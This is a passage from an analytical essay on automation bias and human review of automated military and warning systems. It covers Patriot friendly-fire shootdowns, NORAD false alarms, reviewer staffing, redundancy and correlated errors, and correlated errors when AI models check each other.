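People also check a machine less when it performs steadily. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran two experiments with 40 volunteers, who completed four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator. In the main experiment, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability noticed 33 per cent of its failures, compared with 82 per cent for those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

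In the other experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the system, and they detected its failures well whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend heavily on whether people have other tasks to do at the same time. A reviewer who must also answer the radio and track other aircraft will probably catch fewer mistakes than one who only reviews.

Rare errors are harder to find even without an automated aid. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked 12 people to look for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. They missed 16 per cent when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did.

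Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. For example, they might miss 16 errors if 100 of a machine's 1,000 outputs were wrong, and three if only 10 were wrong. Better automation would still make the system safer, but a tenfold drop in errors before review would become only about a fivefold drop after it. A designer who measures the catch rate in an exercise full of errors will therefore overestimate it for normal use, where errors are rarer.

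In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff questioned the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. When they let people correct their last answer in a simple search, most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggested that people had been pressing the key too quickly. But haste doesn't explain the results in harder tasks. In a 2013 study, 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of cancers when researchers mixed the test mammograms into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and 12 per cent when half of the cases had cancer.

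Later search experiments found that people also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, as though they need more evidence before reporting one. The catch rate and the false rejection rate in the review gate formula therefore tend to rise and fall together. Reviewers told to be more sceptical may catch more wrong labels but also stop more justified shots. A good trigger avoids some of this trade-off by making wrong outputs much less rare among the cases reviewed, for example by raising their share from 1 to 20 per cent.

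### Pilots, doctors and AI advice

Professionals make the same errors as students in laboratory studies, who have little experience and nothing at stake. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a simulator in the 1990s. When a false message reported an engine fire, all the pilots who completed that part of the test shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds later falsely remembered at least one other sign of fire. Investigators should therefore check a crew's account of the evidence against recorded data.

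Experience gives reviewers some protection. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80 per cent of the time when the rating was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found that wrong advice had the same effect when it came from a language model. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on using AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73 per cent for their diagnoses, against 85 per cent for those whose advice had no planted errors. However, a doctor with a written case has more time than an air defence crew.

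People's tendency to trust machines too much seems to depend partly on how much they know about AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries for a 2024 article, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, but this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make some officers worse reviewers by giving them confidence in the system before they understand its faults.

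Colin Holbrook and colleagues found stronger deference in another 2024 study, which simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of images and decided whether a target was an enemy. A robot or an on-screen AI then gave them random advice. Participants reversed most of the decisions the adviser disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers, so neither experiment shows how serving officers would behave with real lives at risk.

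### Two friendly jets shot down in 2003

Just before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. An American Patriot battery detected the second jet as it began its descent. The battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight towards the crew. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

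The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the Patriot crew had so little information. The Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and a descending Tornado fitted it. The inquiry thought the definition should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF set also had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the set before the engines started and found nothing wrong.

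The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have helped if the jet's whole IFF set had lost power, but the battery had few other ways to find out what was in the air. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

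The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable, because its investigators had the jet's data recorder and statements from witnesses in both forces. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

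After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. John Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could leave until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of crew performance in the two shootdowns.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". By Hawley's account, the director only meant to prepare the launchers, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The reported missile was a false track created by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor's seeker searched for a target and found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier.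 The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

The official summary differs from Hawley's account on what the radars had detected and whether the director meant to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version makes the order easier to understand, since "ready" and "fire" had the same effect in that mode. In both versions, the crews treated agreement between similar equipment as strong confirmation.

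The standby setting was a seriously flawed review gate because the action that prepared a launcher also approved the shot. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, a feature the Army later added that requires operators to consent explicitly to engaging a track, separately from preparing to fire.

### Trust, training and missing information

In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Eight of these engagements were clear successes, the ninth was probably one, and none of the missiles caused casualties or damage. But two of the 11 engagements by American batteries hit friendly aircraft.

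The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted military IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than skies with many friendly aircraft, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

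The coalition flew about 4,600 sorties for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. For even half of the alarms to be right, a missile would have to be about 4,600 times as likely as a friendly flight to trigger one. Planners can allow for this beforehand by requiring more evidence when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats.

Hawley traces the errors to Army decisions made long before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. The culture rewarded "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticized training that emphasized rote drills over judgement. Bode and Watts add that the officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant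 who had just finished training.

An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports part of this diagnosis. According to the briefing, the officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained for 12 years mainly to stop ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened. In a paper he wrote in 1992, Hawley had already warned about relying on automatic mode, so his explanation was not only hindsight.

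Still, automation bias only partly explains the Tornado shootdown. The classification, the flight path and the silent IFF all seemed to indicate a missile, and the crew had little contrary evidence to ignore. A more sceptical officer might have waited for the path to change, but that would have risked the battery on a guess. Better communications and a narrower missile definition would have helped even a crew that trusted the machine completely. The F/A-18 shootdown fits Hawley's diagnosis better, although he thought the board was wrong to recommend a reprimand for the tactical director. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the official summary did not specify which ones.

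After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission, so in Hawley's view this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, soldiers on the ground could have died because of a rule meant to protect pilots.

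The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and had them practice situations like those of 2003. But Hawley wrote that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new software. In 2017 he reported that training was not much longer than before and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

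### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis can do much the same things automatically, but the two services have used them differently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare them in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| | Army practice with Patriot around 2003 | Navy practice with Aegis |
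|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Guidance made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine preferred decisions by people |
| Identification | A small crew relied heavily on the computer's classification | Several qualified sailors took part and could identify tracks by hand |
| Training | Drills taught crews to react fast and trust the system | Manuals warned that equipment such as IFF could fail |
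| Best-known mistake | The crews accepted false missile classifications | The Vincennes crew disregarded the computer's correct height data |

The comparison between the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis is good evidence that an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias without changing the equipment. It doesn't show which service had the lower error rate, because the missions and crews differed and nobody has published the number of correct decisions for each system. The Navy's policy of relying on people also failed on the USS Vincennes, where the error killed far more people than the Patriot shootdowns did.

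The 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote acknowledges that IFF equipment may be faulty, but it also tells crews that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew could therefore distrust the machine and still treat a broken transponder as evidence of an attack. Teaching people to question automation is not enough if the rule they fall back on doesn't account for equipment faults.

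### How a small human role comes to seem normal

Bode and Watts think the problem goes beyond individual crews. They studied 28 air defence systems and argue that decades of use have created an unspoken standard for what counts as acceptable human control. Each software update gave the machine a little more to do. Operators were left mostly watching, which looked like a minor job but was extremely difficult because they had to recognise the rare moment when the machine was wrong. Governments kept using the systems, so this arrangement came to seem appropriate without anyone openly agreeing to it.

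"Meaning-less Human Control" proposes three conditions for meaningful control. Operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it fails, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to examine the system's decision instead of just accepting it. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 met none of these conditions well, even though a person approved the shot.

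The argument explains why a rule that only requires "a human" can weaken over time. It is less convincing as an account of steady, one-way change, because after 2003 the Army moved back towards human consent for many engagements, though Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical adjustments. They also cite a 1987 American law that requires an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences fire. The wording Hawley quotes concerns strategic defences against missiles early in their flight, so it doesn't clearly apply to Patriot.

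Their conditions would also be hard for a crew to meet during a real missile attack, so it makes more sense to apply them to the people who set the limits for automatic fire.

### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

A reviewer with a long queue has to choose between working faster and letting targets wait. Suppose analysts receive 1,000 targets a day and need 30 minutes to review each one properly. That is 500 hours of work a day, enough to keep about 21 people reviewing around the clock without a pause. If they spend 80 per cent of their time on reviews and the rest on breaks, handovers and questions, about 26 must be on duty at all times.

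The spare capacity also matters because targets arrive unevenly. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that targets arrive at random and review times vary around 30 minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 99% | Nearly 3 hours |
| 22 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 24 | 87% | 4 minutes |
| 26 | 80% | 1 minute |

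Five extra people cut the average wait from almost three hours to about a minute. Without them, officers would be under constant pressure to shorten reviews. With only five reviewers on duty, each target could get at most 7.2 minutes, even if nobody rested.

The command needs 26 reviewers on duty at any one time, so three eight-hour shifts take 78 people a day. If everyone works five days a week, that requires about 109 people, before allowing for leave and illness. This is a large group, but small compared with the number of people needed to plan and carry out 1,000 attacks a day. A command without enough reviewers can use better triggers to send fewer targets to full review, or it can approve fewer targets. If it instead cut every review to a minute, humans would still appear to be in control, but they would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

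### Twenty seconds for a target

An Israeli intelligence officer who served in the war in Gaza said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the person was male. This is the shortest widely reported review time for planned strikes. He was one of six officers who were sources for Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected members of armed groups. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects, and that a check of several hundred cases had found it right about 90 per cent of the time.

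The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful and allowed under the military's own rules. The officers' account is detailed, but they are anonymous. Records of how long analysts spent on each case could settle much of the dispute, but Israel has not published them.

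If the reported figures were right, a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked on a list of 37,000. Checking whether each person is male would catch few of these errors, since most of them would probably be men too. Reviewing the list at 20 seconds per name would take about 206 hours. At 30 minutes per name, it would take 18,500 hours, or 37 days for the team of 26.

Other reported times are hard to compare because they measure different things.

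| Case | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, British inquiry | About 1 minute | The crew's time to decide whether to fire |
| Tornado, Hawley | Less than 10 seconds | The time available for the engagement decision |
| Lavender, Israeli officer | About 20 seconds | Approval of a person whom the system had marked |
| U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps | 72 seconds | A goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, divided among 20 people |
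| Iran war, first 96 hours | 2.9 minutes | The average interval between targets struck, not a review time |

The Army figures come from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 CSET report by Emelia Probasco. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The 72 seconds is an average derived from the corps's goal, and some decisions would be easy rejections. A brief final check can be reasonable if other analysts have already spent hours on the target. Commands should therefore report both the total time people spent examining the evidence and the time the last approval took.

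### Which remedies help

Having reviewers judge the evidence before they see the machine's answer can limit its influence. Ujué Agudo and colleagues tested this in 2024 with people who judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong AI advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. But in Holbrook's drone study, people judged first and still abandoned many correct answers. Reviewers should therefore record their first judgement and give a reason for any change. They have time to do this when the target is a building or a distant aircraft, but usually not when it is a missile seconds away.

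Showing contrary evidence should help with commission errors, but a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. That year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting an answer, for example by making them wait for it or ask to see it. In their study of 199 participants, the designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. The evidence screen suggested for Flight 655 might therefore work better if it made the reviewer compare the IFF readings before approving the label.

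Interruptions lose their effect if they are common and rarely matter. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the U.S. Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25 radiation machine. It often stopped with an unclear error message, and operators got used to pressing a key to continue. The machine was involved in six overdose accidents in the 1980s, three of them fatal. A request to confirm should therefore appear only when there is something specific to check, and it should identify what that is.

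Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that working in pairs did not solve either problem. In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some trainees experience the aid's failures for themselves. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not completely. A Patriot crew would probably gain more from practising with a descending jet that looks like an anti-radiation missile than from a general warning.

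The Army has some evidence that training built around difficult cases and expert guidance helps. Hawley's team and the air defence school tried such a course with soldiers from a working Patriot unit, and the results were positive. But by 2011 the Army had mostly bought extra training equipment and done little to change how it taught. Telling people they will be held responsible is less promising. In the study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

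Rotating reviewers during a shift can reduce lapses of attention. In experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second. Alternating half-hour periods of watching and rest prevented most of the decline. A missile crew's task is more varied, so a half-hour limit is unproven for them, but it is a reasonable starting point for tests.

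Reviewers should change tasks often within a shift but stay in the same job for years, because moving to a new job every year or two makes them less effective. Hawley found that Army personnel practices often moved Patriot operators before they became fully proficient, which he thought took several years. If each of the 26 reviewers alternates with someone else every half hour, the command needs 52 qualified people on duty, unless it slows the flow of targets.

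## Independent checks and the faults they share

If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of wrong outputs, and do so independently, both will miss only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). People who read the same screen and had the same training tend to miss the same errors, so the share that both miss is usually higher. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several checks at once because they share data, equipment or assumptions.

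### How much a second reviewer adds

Reliability engineers have estimated the effect of shared faults with the beta-factor model since the 1970s, when they developed it for nuclear reactors. The model splits each check's failures into a part that defeats both checks together and a part that affects only one. If each reviewer misses a share q of the errors, and a fraction β of those misses has a shared cause, then

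share that both miss = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If q is 0.3 and β is one half, both reviewers miss about 17 per cent of errors (0.15 + 0.15²). The second reviewer then catches only 42 per cent of the errors the first missed, instead of the 70 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Missed by two reviewers | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 3% |
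| 0.25 | 13% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 23% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

If β is one half, a third reviewer lowers the share of missed errors by only two percentage points, and no number of extra reviewers can bring it below 15 per cent. Halving β for the first two reviewers lowers that share by nearly five points without adding anyone. Engineers often set β at 10 per cent or less for hardware such as pumps and valves. There is no agreed figure for human reviewers, so one half is only an illustration.

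Overlap also affects whether a second review gate is worth adding. In the earlier example, an independent second gate prevented 5.1 units of harm per case and caused 0.93 by rejecting correct outputs. With β at one half, the second gate prevents only 3.1 units, so it is worthwhile only if its delay causes less than 2.2 units of harm, down from 4.2.

| What the reviewers share | Example | How to separate them |
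|---|---|---|
| Data | Several analysts rely on the same outdated record of the Minab school | Give the second reviewer another source, such as a new satellite image |
| Display | Officers on the Vincennes see a 20-mile air corridor drawn as a single line | Show the second reviewer the original readings |
| Training | Patriot crews in 2003 have all learned to trust the software | Use someone from another field, such as an air traffic controller |
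| The first verdict | The task force commander hears "F-14" before he agrees to the plan to fire | Hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded their own |

### Pairs who did no better than individuals

Linda Skitka's team also used their flight simulator to compare individuals with pairs, as *Automation* describes. They tested 144 students, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. The computer aid failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other did multiplication problems to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for monitoring.

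On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unreported events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither having a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction significantly changed either figure. If two students had monitored independently, each missing 31 per cent of the events, both would have missed only about 0.6 of the six, and the experiment should have detected a drop that large. Doing arithmetic may have distracted the second student, but a second officer in a missile battery usually has other work too. Professional pilots flying in pairs also showed automation bias in a NASA simulator, although that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

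One explanation is social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort when they share a task. *Automation* cites a 1989 study by Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

In a 2018 article, Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist in Berlin, reported that people checked an automated system less when a colleague was also monitoring it. In 2023, she and two colleagues asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half worked after a robot and could see which defects it had marked. Of five defects that the robot missed, people working after it found 3.3 on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked over almost the whole surface of the boards, so those who worked after the robot seem to have looked without paying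 full attention.

Two reviewers can miss as many errors as one if each makes less effort because they rely on the other, even when they share no faults. If each reviewer's catch rate drops from 70 to 45 per cent, both will miss about 30 per cent of errors (0.55 × 0.55), the same share that one careful reviewer would miss. Giving each reviewer a separate question helps. One could check the IFF evidence while the other checks the aircraft's path, with each signing only for their own part.

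### Can redundancy reduce safety?

In a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that backups can make a system more dangerous. An added part can cause an accident. For example, if one guard in 1,000 is disloyal, a force of 100 has nearly a 10 per cent chance of including at least one disloyal guard. People may also shirk because they expect someone else to do the work, or take more risks because they trust the backup.

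Each of these can happen in an engagement chain. The standby setting for Patriot launchers was meant as a check, but in Hawley's account it contributed to the second friendly-fire shootdown of 2003. An operator may label a track hostile on weak evidence because the captain will review it later. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq each flew past a pair of helicopters to identify them. The lead pilot called them Iraqi "Hinds". His wingman replied only that he saw two helicopters, and the leader took this as confirmation. The helicopters were U.S. Army Black Hawks, and the pilots shot both down, killing 26 people.

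Defenders of redundancy often start from a 1969 article in which another political scientist, Martin Landau, argued that duplication can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts if one part can fail without damaging the others. Sagan's examples mostly show what happens when that condition does not hold, so the two positions are closer than they look. In practice, they differ on how often real organisations achieve this independence. American missile warning is a good test because its designers tried to build in independence and its false alarms are unusually well documented.

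### Heat, radar and a series of conferences

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described the system after a Senate inquiry. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch. Minutes later, radars on the ground track the missile. Something that resembles a hot engine in satellite data, such as a natural heat source, will not usually resemble a missile on radar.

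The data went to four command posts: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command; the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and a backup centre in Maryland. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to the other three. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four, so officers could compare NORAD's results with the original readings.

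When a warning was unclear, the posts went through a fixed series of conference calls.

| Conference | Who took part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers, with NORAD's commander judging whether there was a threat | 3,703 routine and 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
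| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | 0 |

### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, test data entered NORAD's live warning system and simulated a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the attack appeared at all four command posts, which made a local fault seem unlikely. But NORAD's computers had supplied the data to all four, so the matching displays were no stronger evidence of an attack than a single display.

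In a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter why the alarm had been dismissed. Within a minute of the alarm, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm less than six minutes after it began.

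The alarm still led NORAD to launch ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Wright adds that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and *Machine Failing* describes preparations to retaliate. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. Although Brown had a reason to be reassuring, he wrote within two weeks and had access to the commands' own reports, so his account is probably more accurate.

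Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials had refused for lack of money. Afterwards it built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The new centre removed the cause of the alarm, while the direct sensor links had only limited its effects.

### A faulty chip and screens that disagreed, 1980

NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some zeros with twos. On 28 May, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act.

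According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the same screen showed two submarine-launched missiles at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, and the count soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, the Strategic Air Command ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After six minutes, its screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing until the twelfth minute, then 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 more that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen, which got its data by another route, never showed any missiles.

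Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts had recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the screens at each post showed something different. In 1979 the screens had matched because they shared one false input. This time the fault altered each post's messages at random, so comparing screens was enough to expose it.

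The conferences made one part of the alarm worse. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedures, that call led the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The president's command aircraft also taxied into takeoff position, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and the bomber alert ended a minute later.

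On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. A new software check failed to stop them. Bomber crews started their engines again, but this time the alert went no further than a missile display conference and ended after 17 minutes.

Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) that the chip was only one of three causes. The software had too little error checking, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending. Fixing any one of the three beforehand would have prevented the alerts or ended them sooner. The system contained 552 circuit boards broadly similar to the one that failed, so replacing a single chip would have left the same weakness in the others.

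The repairs made the checks more independent. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, but lost some displays that helped in assessing an attack. Engineers changed the format of the test message and added an alarm at NORAD that sounded whenever a real warning went out. They also added cyclic redundancy codes. The sender calculates a short code from each message and sends both, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check whether the message changed on the way. Such a code would have caught the stray twos but not the 1979 test data, which the computers transmitted correctly.

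The Strategic Air Command also changed its rule for starting engines. By July, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, it was to wait for NORAD's statement of confidence or for data directly from the sensors. Waiting prevents needless alerts but uses up minutes that bombers would need to escape a real attack. Hart and Goldwater had defended the quick reaction for this reason. They also doubted whether the crews could have handled a real attack while still tracing false data.

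| False alarm | Alert steps | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Ten fighters and the president's command aircraft took off | No detections by satellites or radars; threat assessment conference |
| 3 June 1980 | Bomber crews started engines; the Pacific command aircraft took off and the president's taxied | No detections by sensors; conflicting screens; threat assessment conference |
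| 6 June 1980 | Bomber crews started engines | No detections by sensors; missile display conference |

### What the sensors could not rule out

Brown thought the 1979 alarm showed that the system was sound, because it corrected errors before they could "cascade in a dangerous way". But Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and avoided asking why such small faults could get so far through the system. The same alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

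Such a coincidence was quite possible. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as a training exercise, and the predicted path of one seemed to threaten the United States. If the chip had failed that morning, officers checking the satellites would have found real launches.

One side's alert measures can also look to the other side like evidence of an attack. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter after the 1979 alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a U.S. defence official could not promise that they wouldn't. If both countries had raised their alert levels, each could have taken the other's precautions as confirmation of an attack.

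Both Brown and Sagan have a good case. The different sensors worked every time, and without them the 1979 alarm would have been very hard to dismiss. But the faults got as far as they did because NORAD's computers had no equivalent check. False reports continued afterwards, and GAO found in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those of the other commands still did not process data identically.

### One officer's judgement, 1983

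The Soviet Union also had satellites and ground radars, but its response to its best-known false alarm depended much more on one person. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, as Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. Tension was high, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more.

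According to Physics Today, Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was fairly new. Ground radars later showed nothing unusual, but they could not have detected real missiles until minutes after launch, so Petrov had to decide without them. Investigators blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected from high clouds. The four reports that followed the first therefore probably had the same cause and added little evidence, much like repeated reports on a data link.

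Petrov's reasoning was sound, but it depended on his theory of how the enemy would behave. The crew of the Vincennes also had a theory. They believed Iran was about to attack, and this led them to shoot down an airliner. Another officer in Petrov's position might have feared a small first strike against Soviet leaders and reported the warning as real.

Even then, war would not necessarily have followed. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) warns that the popular story of Petrov averting a nuclear war may not be quite correct. Pavel Podvig, who runs the project, thinks Petrov probably did not prevent a strike single-handedly. Although the first assessment rested almost entirely on Petrov, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide to launch, and the radars would have given them a reason to wait.

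### When one AI system checks another

Using a second AI model to check the first is cheap and fast, but tests suggest that the two often share faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models have the same developer or base architecture, and also when each is accurate. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of those that remain.

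*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) measured which everyday calculations several models got right or wrong. A correlation of 0 would mean that their failures were unrelated, and 1 that they failed on exactly the same problems. The highest figure was 0.65, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more distinctive, at about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the others. For two checkers with the same miss rate q and a correlation r,

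share that both miss = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

If each missed 30 per cent of errors, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that 17 per cent got past both, as in the example with β at one half. At a correlation of 0.65, 23 per cent would get past both. These correlations come from arithmetic problems, so those for radar tracks may be quite different.

Averaging several models' estimates also helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. For three equally accurate forecasters with no consistent bias, averaging cuts the typical error by 42 per cent if their errors are uncorrelated, 32 per cent if the correlation is 0.2, and 8 per cent if it is 0.77.

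A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

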